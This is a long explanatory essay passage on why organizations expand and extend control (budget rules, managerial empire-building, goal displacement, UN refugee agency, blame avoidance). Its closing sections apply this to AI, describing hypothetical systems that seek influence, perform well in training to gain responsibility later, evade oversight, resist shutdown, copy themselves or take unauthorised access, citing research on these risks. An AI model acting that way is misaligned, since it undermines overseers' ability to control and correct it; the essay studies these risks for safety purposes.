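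Rules can also conflict. *Testing the limits of incrementalism*, a study of spending decisions by 403 English local authorities from 1981 to 1996, examines two possible rules of thumb. One is to protect the real level of services, and the other is to follow central government's spending guidelines. If prices rise by 5 percent and the guideline allows spending to rise by only 3 percent, a council cannot follow both rules unless it finds a cheaper way to provide the services.

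A spending cap overrides the agency's multiplier. If the agency in the first example may grow by no more than 2 percent a year, its budget can rise by only 22 percent in ten years instead of 72 percent. The cap works only while the legislature keeps to it. The 1985 law behind the Congressional Budget Office's projections also set yearly limits on the US federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if Congress exceeded them. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and replaced them in 1990 with spending caps that exempted emergency spending.

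Caps on budget growth can even encourage spending. An agency that would have asked for 1 percent more may ask for 2 percent if it starts to see a 2 percent cap as its entitlement.

A hiring freeze limits staff instead of money. An agency with 1,000 employees that loses 5 percent of them a year and replaces nobody will have about 857 after three years. Like Parkinson's promotions, the cuts do not depend on the work to be done. They fall wherever people happen to resign, so an inspection team might lose half its members while an office with little to do loses none.

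Governments usually allow exceptions to hiring freezes, and managers find substitutes such as contractors and overtime. In 1982 the US General Accounting Office reviewed four recent government-wide freezes and concluded that they had little effect on the number of federal employees. Agencies can refill their vacancies when a freeze ends, unless the legislature has stopped funding those posts.

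## Do company managers build empires?

A government agency needs its sponsor's approval for each budget, while a profitable company can use its earnings to expand. The managers who decide how to spend that money usually own little of the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the shares. A chief executive with 2 percent of the shares who spends $10 million on an unnecessary head office bears only $200,000 of the cost. Economists call the losses from this conflict of interest agency costs, because managers act as the owners' agents. One possible result of the conflict is empire-building, or expanding a company beyond the size that serves its owners.

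### Sales, growth and staff

William Baumol suggested in 1959 that managers try to sell as much as possible once profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a product costs $20 a unit to make, and its price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units sold. The company makes its largest profit, $1,600, by selling 40 units for a total of $2,400. If shareholders will accept a profit of $1,500, managers can sell 50 units for a total of $2,500.

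Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers want growth, but that the threat of takeover limits it. Unprofitable expansion lowers the share price, and an outsider may then buy the company cheaply and replace its managers. In the same year Oliver Williamson proposed that managers value particular kinds of spending, especially on staff and perks. His managers resemble the officials in Niskanen's revised theory, who want money beyond what their work requires.

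All these theories imply that managers spend more on expansion when owners have less control over them, although Williamson's managers might hire more head-office assistants instead of building factories.

### Free cash flow and the oil industry

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) argued that this conflict should be worst in companies with large free cash flow, which is the cash left after funding every worthwhile project. A project is worthwhile if its future income is worth more than the project costs, given what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

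Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and has $40 million of worthwhile projects, so its free cash flow is $60 million. Its shareholders could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. If managers invest the $60 million in something that returns 5 percent a year indefinitely, the investment is worth only $30 million. The company is larger, but its owners have lost $30 million.

Jensen argued that managers keep such money because it increases the resources under their control and lets them pursue projects without persuading investors to fund each one. He cited Gordon Donaldson's study of 12 large companies, whose managers tried to maximize the cash, credit and other purchasing power they controlled rather than the company's value to shareholders. Jensen added that companies tend to reward middle managers with promotion, and need to grow to create enough senior posts. This could produce expansion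 by stored rule, since the promotion system can push a company to grow even if nobody wants it to be larger.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought oil companies enormous amounts of cash. People then used less oil, exploration became more expensive, and the industry had more refineries and reserves than it needed. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for 200 leading American firms.

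The companies kept exploring, even though one analyst estimated that the oil and gas they found was worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar they spent. When an oil company announced higher spending on exploration and development between 1975 and 1981, its share price tended to fall, whereas investors generally welcomed higher investment by industrial companies.

Habit could explain some of this exploration. Suppose a company has $900 million in old wells that earn 20 percent and $100 million in new ones that earn 5 percent. It earns 18.5 percent overall, so managers who look only at the total may conclude that drilling still pays. Levitt and March would call this superstitious learning.

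Habit is a poor explanation for the oil industry's other purchases. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and an office equipment maker. Managers had to choose these companies and negotiate for them. Jensen counted the acquisitions among the least successful of the decade, though he blamed bad luck as well as the managers' lack of experience outside oil. He also noted that an acquisition at least passes cash to the acquired company's shareholders, who may use it better.

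Jensen proposed debt as the remedy. Managers can promise higher dividends and cut them later, but lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses its payments. If the company in the example borrowed $500 million at 10 percent and gave the money to shareholders, interest would use $50 million of its $60 million in free cash flow each year. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco restructured voluntarily. The three bought back between 25 and 53 percent of their shares and cut investment, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35 percent.

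Many managers do return cash to shareholders. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 working paper, reports that companies at the stage when they pay out cash dominate American stock markets by value and earnings. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make corporate governance more efficient, so evidence from the 1980s may overstate how freely managers can spend now.

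### Does a larger company pay its chief executive more?

Jensen cited research by Kevin Murphy showing that managers' pay rises with their company's sales. Comparisons of American companies have commonly found that a company with twice the sales pays its chief executive about 20 to 25 percent more. Johnson and Libecap found little or no such link for federal employees.

A manager who doubles a company's size will not necessarily get such a raise. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that large companies pay more because they compete for the most talented managers, whose decisions affect more money at a large company. If so, the extra pay rewards talent, and a mediocre manager could not earn it by buying other companies. Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen's 2001 study of banks, which comes closer to testing for empire-building, found that chief executives' pay generally rose after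 a merger, even when the merger lowered the bank's share price.

### Companies that won lawsuits

A company that earns more usually has better opportunities too, so a rise in its investment need not mean that managers are wasting money. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) avoided this problem by studying companies that received cash from lawsuits about past matters, such as a patent on a product they no longer made. From 110 companies that had won or lost awards in the 1980s, they selected 11 winners whose awards were large and had little or no bearing on their current business.

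The median award, after tax and legal fees, was $8.9 million, or 22 percent of the company's assets. These companies had poor prospects. Investors valued the median company at only 52 percent of the book value of its assets, which suggests they expected little from further investment.

Managers who serve their shareholders might still invest a windfall if outside finance is too expensive. Suppose a company has ten million shares that are really worth $20 each, but investors who know less than its managers will pay only $10. To raise $10 million, it has to issue a million new shares. If it spends the money on a project worth $12 million, the company is worth $212 million, or about $19.27 a share. The existing owners lose money even though the project is good, so managers acting for them would wait until they had the cash.

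Blanchard and his co-authors compared this theory with one in which managers want to keep the company independent and themselves in charge. For companies with such poor prospects, the theories predict different uses of the money:

| | Managers serve shareholders, but outside finance is costly | Managers protect their own control | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | None | None or a little | 6% of the award |
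| Acquisitions | Few | Many | 101% of the award |
| Extra dividends | More | None | 0% of the award |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | None | More | 16% of the award |

DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC, which had mined uranium, moved into pilot training. Companies soon sold many of their new businesses. Most also borrowed more, although they had just received cash and had few good uses for it. When they bought back shares, they mostly bought them from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

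These actions look planned. Managers who reinvested out of habit would have put the money into the business they knew, and would have had no reason to single out powerful shareholders. But the managers seem to have wanted independence more than size, since many of the companies were also closing operations. The closures partly support the theory of costly finance, because a company may need cash to pay for shrinking. UNC's environmental cleanup alone cost about 54 percent of its award.

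Blanchard and colleagues also noticed that San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury, three companies that made no significant acquisitions, merged with others within three years. They suggested that managers have to waste spare cash because other managers will otherwise buy the company and waste it. If so, selection favours companies that spend, even when their managers would prefer to return the money.

Three companies is a very small sample, and Jamesbury had not kept its cash. It built a new plant and paid out more than half its award in dividends. The study's figures also show no acquisitions by a fourth company, Howell, which did not merge in those years. Its chief executive had raised his own stake to 53 percent, so nobody could take it over without his consent.

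The estimates of waste also vary. By one of the study's measures, the median company was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put its investment and research money into an account paying 10 percent. By another, the median loss was only $55,000.

### When the oil price fell

*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) tests the opposite case, a fall in cash. It examines what oil companies did with their other businesses after the price of oil dropped sharply in 1986. Less money from oil should not have turned a good investment in a chemical plant into a bad one. But the companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses compared with the typical firm in the same industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

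One possible explanation for the result is that outside finance is expensive, so companies have to give up good projects when their income falls. The result also fits Jensen's theory if the subsidized units had been poor investments all along. Head offices could also have produced it by habit, if they shared out whatever cash came in.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed the finding, concluding that oil income had not significantly affected investment in the companies' other businesses. Most of the companies were rich in cash, and few behaved as if a shortage had forced them to cut investment. If Schnure is right, there is no effect for either theory to explain.

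If managers spent whatever came in out of habit, we would also expect investment to rise soon after the cash arrived. HKUST (2012) summarizes a study by Sudipto Dasgupta, Thomas Noe and Zhen Wang, who found that companies first use extra cash to reduce debt and build up reserves, and invest more only later. The delay is evidence against an automatic spending rule, though managers may still be saving the money for expansion.

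### A preference for a quiet life

If managers want empires, they should build more when they have less to fear from a takeover. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Buyers often planned to repay the loans that funded a takeover by selling parts of the company. These "business combination" laws blocked such sales for three to five years unless the board had approved the buyer in advance.

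Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study about 224,000 yearly observations of American factories from 1976 to 1995. A company comes under the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its factories are. They could therefore compare two New York factories subject to the same local economic conditions, one owned by a Delaware company that gained protection in 1988 and the other by a California company that did not.

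Protected companies closed or sold fewer factories, but they also built or bought fewer. For every 100 factories, companies in the whole sample lost about nine a year and gained six or seven. The laws reduced the losses by about 2.5 and the gains by about 1.9. Neither companies' overall size nor their spending on existing factories changed significantly. Production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and office workers' by about 4 percent, while productivity and profitability fell.

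Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager prefers a quiet life. Managers with secure jobs avoid closing factories, because that means confronting a union, and avoid opening them, because that means learning about a new market. Such managers may hold on to resources the owners would rather release, but they do not seek more.

Williamson's theory did better than the others. Employment in head offices and other administrative offices rose by roughly 9 to 12 percent. This was the only sign of active empire-building in the study. The lower estimate is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the office data cover only four years.

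The finding on size also doesn't rule out some growth in protected companies. Their capital rose by about 2 percent on the best estimate, but the margin of error allows for a rise of nearly 7 percent. Factory openings were also unusually high in the year before a law passed, which suggests that the companies being compared were already on slightly different trends.

The study does not directly contradict Jensen, who expected waste mainly in companies with plenty of cash and few good projects. An average over thousands of factories could hide a minority of such companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly say that research on acquisitions naturally includes more empire-builders than a sample of all managers would.

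### Were the takeover laws a fair test?

Other economists have since questioned how much these laws changed. Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had earlier takeover laws, which gave managers very strong protection until a Supreme Court decision in 1982. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore treated some of the most protected years as unprotected. Many companies also had their own defences, and some had lobbied for the laws.

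Karpoff and Wittry repeated earlier tests of seven outcomes, including capital spending, asset growth and profitability. Once they allowed for these complications, business combination laws no longer had a significant effect on four of the seven. Companies with their own defences showed no significant change in any of them. The tests did not cover factory openings and closures, but the quiet-life result depends on the same laws, so much of the doubt applies to it too.

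Karpoff and Wittry counted more than 40 further papers that had used takeover laws in this way. In *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2022), Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues warn that testing so many outcomes will turn up some effects by chance. If a law had no effect on 40 unrelated outcomes, a researcher using the usual 5 percent standard would still have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Many published results on these laws were no longer statistically significant after a correction for this problem. The criticism is more serious for the later studies than for Bertrand and Mullainathan, who were among the first to use the laws.

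Protection from takeover may even help some companies. *Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* cites evidence that this protection encourages important business partners to invest in their relationship with the company. For example, a supplier may be more willing to build special equipment for a customer whose managers are likely to stay.

### Overconfident managers

A manager can also overexpand a company while trying to make its shareholders rich. In a 2008 study, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives had about 65 percent higher odds than others of making an acquisition in a given year.

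Overconfident managers tend to think that investors undervalue their company, so they avoid issuing shares and spend the company's cash instead. Their investment therefore rises and falls with cash flow, as it would under Jensen's theory. They intend to expand but misjudge the benefits. Giving them more shares would not correct this, since they already risk their own money on their judgement.

### Lobbying for money inside the company

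Division managers may want expansion even when the chief executive does not. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), introduced the idea of influence costs, the losses an organization suffers when its members lobby for decisions that benefit them. Managers spend time lobbying and distort the information they pass on, so head office makes worse decisions. The rules a company adopts to discourage lobbying can also do harm, for example if they prevent useful transfers between divisions.

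Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and intended to run it independently. Houston had paid key staff large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers and 25 percent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied Houston's pay, which would have made an exception harder to defend. Houston would not have faced that pressure as a separate company.

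Division managers who expect head office to cut their requests can pad them, as agency heads do. Suppose head office grants 80 percent of every request for capital, so a division that needs $10 million asks for $12.5 million. The padding does no harm if every division exaggerates equally and head office allows for it. But a division that needs only $8 million can also ask for $12.5 million, and head office may be unable to tell which division needs less.

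Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, studied 165 conglomerates in 1979 and found that divisions in industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent companies in the same industries, while divisions in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned few shares, so Scharfstein attributed it to the conflict between head office and investors. Lobbying could also help explain it, and a custom of giving every division a portion of the investment budget would produce much the same figures.

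Some companies reward growth because their managers are too cautious. Milgrom and Roberts cite work by Bengt Holmström and Joan Ricart on division managers who avoid risky but profitable projects for fear of hurting their careers. A company can counter this by rewarding investment and growth for their own sake, while approving only projects with a high expected return. Suppose the company pays 10 percent for capital and requires projects to return 15 percent. A manager who expects a project to return 8 percent now has a reason to forecast 15, and head office may know too little about the business to object. The reward makes sense while good projects are plentiful. If it stays in place after they run out, managers will keep proposing investments and the company will keep growing.

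## How do an organization's rules extend its control beyond its task?

A company that keeps investing ends up with more factories and staff, but its authority, which is harder to measure, does not always grow with them. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson calls the usual emphasis on the size of government misleading. In 1971 the US government paid out $54 billion in social insurance, but the Social Security Administration had only 73,000 employees, many of them doing purely routine work. A clerk who calculates a pension from a fixed formula has almost no say over who gets it, while a permit official with no money to give out can stop a building from going up.

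### When rules become ends

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which following the rules replaces the purpose behind them. It begins with a sensible rule, such as a city's requirement, introduced after a large garage collapsed, that a second engineer sign the plans for such garages. Managers need staff to follow the rule reliably, so they reward obedience with promotions and pensions. They can check for a signature in seconds, but they can't tell by looking at a safe garage whether the second engineer read the plans. Staff gradually come to treat collecting signatures as the job itself, and eventually they insist on the rule even where it defeats its purpose.

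Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's plane over the South Pole in 1929. US officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required, although he had spent that time at an American base. Wilson found a similar pattern among federal workplace safety inspectors, according to davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* (1989). They concentrated on minor safety violations that were easy to write up and neglected more important health hazards that were harder to measure.

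An organization gains control when it carries its existing rules into new areas. Goal displacement alone does not give an office more power. The officials who refused Balchen already controlled citizenship, and the safety inspectors were neglecting part of their task. Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that bureaucracies often adjust their missions to fit a familiar rulebook. When the United Nations (UN) began to intervene in civil conflicts, for example, it sent peacekeepers trained to stand between two national armies, because it had no other units in sufficient numbers. Its officials also came to treat an election as proof of success, and held elections even where the evidence suggested they were premature. In Bosnia, the vote confirmed the ethnic division that the UN had intervened to prevent.

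### The March of Dimes

Survival can also replace an organization's original purpose as its main goal. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* reports that Columbia University researcher David Sills studied the charity's volunteers for a 1957 book, when the charity had to decide what the volunteers should do once polio was beaten.

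Its leaders had started planning for this before they had a vaccine. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, report that in 1951 the charity's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to become obsolete. O'Connor recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to worry about the future. In 1954 Gallup polled 2,000 members of the public, and a Columbia research bureau interviewed 1,000 more, along with 234 leaders of local chapters. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for judging new causes and identified 16 problems that needed urgent attention.

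Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in April 1955. The following year, the charity's leaders considered old age and mental illness but chose arthritis and birth defects. O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958.

The charity therefore expanded its mission by plan, after five years of surveys and meetings, but its existing routines shaped that plan. Glasser wanted a health problem that threatened people of every region and class, because the charity raised its money through small gifts from millions of people. Its leaders worried that volunteers would have little useful to do about mental illness. The leaders were partly choosing a cause to suit the organization, though they also looked for neglected problems where their experience of virus research would help. O'Connor thought that disbanding such a capable organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

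The new mission did not bring in more money. Donations fell for ten years after the vaccine, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. In 1964 the charity handed its arthritis work to a reorganized specialist foundation. An organization bent on expansion would probably not have done this. Donations rose again in 1965, when it concentrated on birth defects. By 2008 its revenue was more than $244 million, but after inflation this was only about half the $64 million the public had given in 1954.

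The case cannot show how often successful charities look for another cause, because a charity that closed as soon as the disease it fought was under control would have attracted much less attention.

### Authority from categories

International organizations can have authority that does not depend on money. According to Barnett and Finnemore, the World Bank has influenced development policy far more than its share of aid would suggest. They argue that such organizations have influence because people tend to accept decisions that follow impersonal rules and because the staff have expertise that others lack.

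Officials use this authority to classify people. The World Bank, for instance, has criteria that separate peasants from farmers and day labourers, and it treats only some of these groups as having knowledge relevant to development.

Officials also help to define words such as "development" and "security". When security meant protection from foreign armies, the UN had little reason to intervene in how a government treated its own people. During the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, the UN Security Council classified human rights abuses as threats to security, which gave the UN grounds to become involved. A definition can also suit the organization that writes it. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that a World Bank report on Lesotho bore little resemblance to the country that historians and geographers knew, but described exactly the problems that the bank knew how to solve.

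Finally, officials spread norms, or standards of acceptable behaviour, and one norm can lead to another. The UN and the European Union train police in non-Western countries because they believe Western policing helps democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. So a police course can turn into a program to reform a country's whole legal system, even if nobody intended this at the start.

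Barnett and Finnemore think that officials spread norms deliberately, and that many see it as their mission. An official who wants better policing can plan every step of police reforms without planning to increase the organization's power.

### The UN refugee agency

One of Barnett and Finnemore's main cases is the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), which the UN General Assembly created in December 1950 to give refugees legal protection and help them find permanent homes. Governments wanted a small, temporary office, so they gave it a three-year term and a first-year budget of about $300,000, and barred it from appealing to them for more money without the Assembly's approval. The 1951 Refugee Convention, which the office supervises, covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, and governments could limit their obligations further to events in Europe.

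The office's role grew partly because of how it classified people. When about 200,000 people fled Hungary after the failed uprising of 1956, they seemed to fall outside the Convention, which covered only people displaced by events before 1951. The office's lawyers reasoned that the Hungarians qualified because the real cause of their flight was the communist takeover of the late 1940s. Staff also accepted them as a group instead of examining each person's case first. From 1957 the General Assembly let the High Commissioner use "good offices", or informal help, for people whose legal status was disputed, such as the Chinese in Hong Kong. Governments removed the Convention's date limit in 1967, and in 2003 the Assembly dropped the requirement to renew the office's term.

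As the staff gained experience, they earned a reputation for expertise, which gave them more control over refugees. Barnett and Finnemore describe a view among officials that refugees are powerless by definition, so nobody has to consult them about asylum or returning home. The office could make life-and-death decisions for refugees, who had no vote on its budget or rules.

The office also loosened its rules on returning refugees to their own countries. Before 1980, it regarded return as one of three lasting solutions, along with settlement in the country of refuge or in a third country, and insisted that return be safe and voluntary. Later manuals and resolutions weighed those conditions against other goals, such as making peace. As exceptions accumulated, more refugees went home against their will. Barnett and Finnemore compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space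 shuttle *Challenger*, in which engineers and managers gradually accepted risks they had once debated. Newer staff may not know that a practice was once considered dangerous. But Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of this process in an international organization, and they offer the refugee case only as a likely example.

### What powerful states wanted

A sceptic could argue that powerful governments wanted the office to do more, and that its officials found legal reasons to oblige rather than acting independently. Hungary fits this explanation well, because Austria asked for help with the refugees and Western governments were eager to support people who had fled communism.

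The office's rules on returning refugees may fit this pattern too. Lawyers in its Protection Division defended refugees' right not to be sent back into danger, while its regional bureaus were more willing to take risks to satisfy member states. Policy moved towards the bureaus' position. The office may therefore have gained control over refugees while yielding to governments.

The strongest evidence of the office's independence comes from cases in which it acted against the wishes of a powerful state. In the early 1950s the United States preferred to fund refugee agencies that it could control more closely. The office obtained about $3 million from the Ford Foundation, a private American charity, and used it to move from legal protection into practical assistance. Later in the decade it helped Algerians who had fled to Tunisia and Morocco, although France regarded Algeria as French territory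 and did not want them treated as victims of persecution. Even then, the office had some political backing, since Tunisia had asked for help and the General Assembly approved. The office still depends mainly on voluntary contributions from governments, so it cannot ignore them for long.

Barnett and Finnemore accept that strong states sometimes determine what international organizations do, but argue that theories treating these organizations as mere tools of states give researchers no way to discover when the organizations act independently. However, their article illustrates a theory with selected cases and does not measure how often states control the organizations or how often the organizations act independently.

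Many officials at NATO, the Western military alliance, opposed its expansion after the Cold War, and officials at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also opposed their organization's growth. Barnett and Finnemore cite this resistance as evidence against Niskanen's theory that officials want larger budgets. But the NATO case also supports the sceptic, because the alliance expanded anyway, which suggests that governments were the ones who wanted it.

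### Agencies that turn down work

Wilson found similar reluctance in American agencies. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) notes that he rejected attempts to explain regulatory agencies as rational budget maximizers. davekasten lists some of his examples. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two thirds of its budget. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want money to investigate drug trafficking, because its agents could not solve the drug trade as they could solve a kidnapping.

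The FBI also stayed away from drug cases because its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to keep agents away from temptation, according to the Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, an earlier book by Wilson. Drug dealers can afford large bribes, and a corruption scandal could have damaged the whole bureau. The FBI received authority over drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death, when the Attorney General ordered it.

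An unwanted task can also disrupt work that an agency does well. Social Security employees took pride in sending pensioners their payments on time and welcomed longer opening hours that helped them do it. When Congress asked them to administer disability benefits as well, they had to judge whether applicants were unable to work. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines.

These examples contradict the idea that every agency wants more of everything. But Wilson chose them to show how much agencies vary, so we cannot infer from them how often agencies refuse work. Refusals may also attract more notice than the many times an agency accepts another program.

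### Avoiding blame

Officials may also want a smaller remit because they expect more blame for a failure than credit for a success. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, since voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If an official would gain one point of credit if a new task succeeded and lose thirty if it failed, they should turn it down even with a 95 percent chance of success, because they would lose about half a point on average by accepting.

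The wish to avoid blame can increase an agency's control over other people. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood describes officials who avoid blame by giving up risky activities and others who protect themselves by following fixed procedures. A permit official who would be blamed if a garage collapsed, but not if a safe one opened a year late, has good reason to demand a soil survey and a third signature. Each new requirement gives the office another ground for refusing a permit. Builders then have to do more of what the office asks, even though its staff and budget haven't grown.

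Such a requirement can become a stored rule. Later officials may keep it without working out whether it does any good, because an official who removes it will be an obvious person to blame for the next accident, even if the requirement never prevented one.

### Control without growth

Wilson thought agency heads often care more about autonomy than size. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarizes his view that executives guard their organization's turf, meaning the tasks it regards as its own. American Affairs quotes Daniel Carpenter's definition of bureaucratic autonomy as an agency's ability to pursue its agenda even when politicians and organized interests oppose it. By this definition, autonomy is a form of power, and an agency can gain it by refusing to grow.

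The American armed services sometimes accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon. Suppose a service has $10 billion but needs approval for how it spends $6 billion. If it accepts $9 billion with no approval required, its budget falls by a tenth, but the amount it can spend as it chooses rises from $4 billion to $9 billion. The officials in Dunleavy's theory of bureau-shaping make a similar trade when they give up routine staff for more influence over policy. Losing the money may not endanger the organization much, since larger budgets did little to protect the agencies in Lewis's study from closure.

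An organization may seek autonomy because its task requires it, rather than to gain power. A scientific agency may need protection from politicians to publish accurate results, and an agency that refuses an unsuitable task may only want to keep doing its current one well. The armed services' bargain is harder to classify, because less oversight might let commanders buy what they need more quickly or buy whatever they like.

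An agency that defends its turf can also limit what others can do. Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* compares Frontex, which coordinates the policing of the European Union's external borders, with Europol, the Union's law enforcement agency. Both depend on cooperation from national authorities, which worked with Frontex but protected their turf against Europol. Busuioc attributes the difference to what cooperation with each agency meant for the national authorities' own turf and reputation. A police force can withhold information from Europol without hiring anyone or asking for a larger budget.

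## How good a precedent are organizations for AI systems?

The police officers who keep information from Europol have careers and reputations to protect. An AI system has neither, but some researchers expect AI systems to gain resources in some of the same ways that organizations do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organizations sometimes expand because of stored rules or selection, without anyone planning it.
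2. Training an AI system also selects some behaviour over the rest and stores it.
3. Extra resources, such as money, computing time or access to other computers, help with most of the tasks that people train AI systems to do.
4. A trained system might therefore acquire resources without planning to.

The claims about training and resources could support the conclusion without the example of organizations. Organizations add a case where the process has already happened, so how good a precedent they are depends on how closely they resemble AI systems. Their record is also mixed, since many officials and managers do not try to expand.

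### Christiano's influence-seeking patterns

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the comparison in his online essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He names organisms, "corrupt bureaucrats" and "companies obsessed with growth" as patterns that seek to expand their own influence. He argues that once such a pattern appears, it tends to gain influence and can eventually dominate a large system, unless competition or deliberate effort holds it back. So far, this argument relies only on the kind of selection that favoured the firm with a rule of growing by 12 percent a year.

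Christiano describes machine learning as trying out an enormous number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. He expects it eventually to produce policies with a detailed understanding of the world. A policy that sought influence would then score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

This step requires more than habit, because the system has to understand that people will give more responsibility to a system that performs well, and that the responsibility will be useful later. A corrupt bureaucrat might behave modestly during an audit in order to get a larger department afterwards, but that takes planning, which a spreadsheet that adds one percent to every line can't do. Unplanned growth in organizations is therefore a better precedent for the start of Christiano's argument than for the rest of it.

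Christiano does not know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for concern is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while its developers intend a much narrower range of goals. More reassuringly, developers gradually modify policies that already work, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Later, however, seeking slightly more influence could raise its score as much as understanding the intended goal slightly better.

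He also thinks that influence-seeking would be hard to root out. Any "immune system" that suppresses it has to know more than the system it polices, much as a council can refuse a padded budget only if it can find out what the work costs. This worry is weaker when a system takes extra resources out of habit. Such a system has no reason to stop when someone is checking, so a test should catch the habit if it includes the situation that triggers it.

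### What training rewards

Unlike markets, which can favour a firm simply for growing, training does not favour an AI system simply for acquiring resources. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A habit of acquiring resources therefore becomes stronger only if the resources raise the score.

AI systems sometimes learn to take control of resources even when they are not directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with movable blocks and to lock away the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear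 how much planning the players did. Habit may have been enough, which makes the experiment a close match for the argument that organizations can pursue power without a plan.

Other training gives a system little reason to acquire anything. A system scored on solving mathematics problems has no use for extra money or access, unless it can reach the answer key. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 prompts at 16 points across several stages of training. The last stage used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They used another model to judge whether each answer contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

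At the first of these points, 25.0 percent of the answers did. The share rose to 38.2 percent after training on preferences between answers, peaked at 46.1 percent early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent between the first point and the last.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always strengthen this tendency, and here it ended up weakening it. But the prompts tested only what the model wrote, not what it would do with real tools. A second judge also agreed with the first only 69 percent of the time on average. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If the model's reasoning grew longer, this limit may have cut off some later answers before they reached anything a judge would flag.

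Carlsmith suggests that training may also reinforce "cognitive habits" that steer a system away from even considering plans to seek power, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they observe. People, for example, rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want. But he argues that murder seldom serves people's aims anyway, so they lose little by ignoring it. An AI system with the wrong aims would have to perform what he calls "a delicate dance", continually overlooking plans that would serve those aims even though it knew enough to find them.

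His reply applies mainly to systems that search through possible plans. In a system that runs on stored responses, a habit of staying within limits isn't necessarily more fragile than a habit of exceeding them, and either may fail in an unfamiliar situation. Carlsmith also restates the worry without mentioning plans. If a system reliably produces some result in many circumstances, we might expect it to gain power in a new one where doing so would help produce that result. He finds this less convincing if the system's training selected against any power-seeking that developers could see.

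### Copying, refusal and revision

A developer can copy a trained model exactly, which no franchise can do with its routines. Every copy therefore has the same bad habits, while a bad habit in one permit office affects one city. If a model takes access it should not have in one task out of 10,000, and people give its copies ten million tasks a day, this will happen 1,000 times a day, although most users will never see it.

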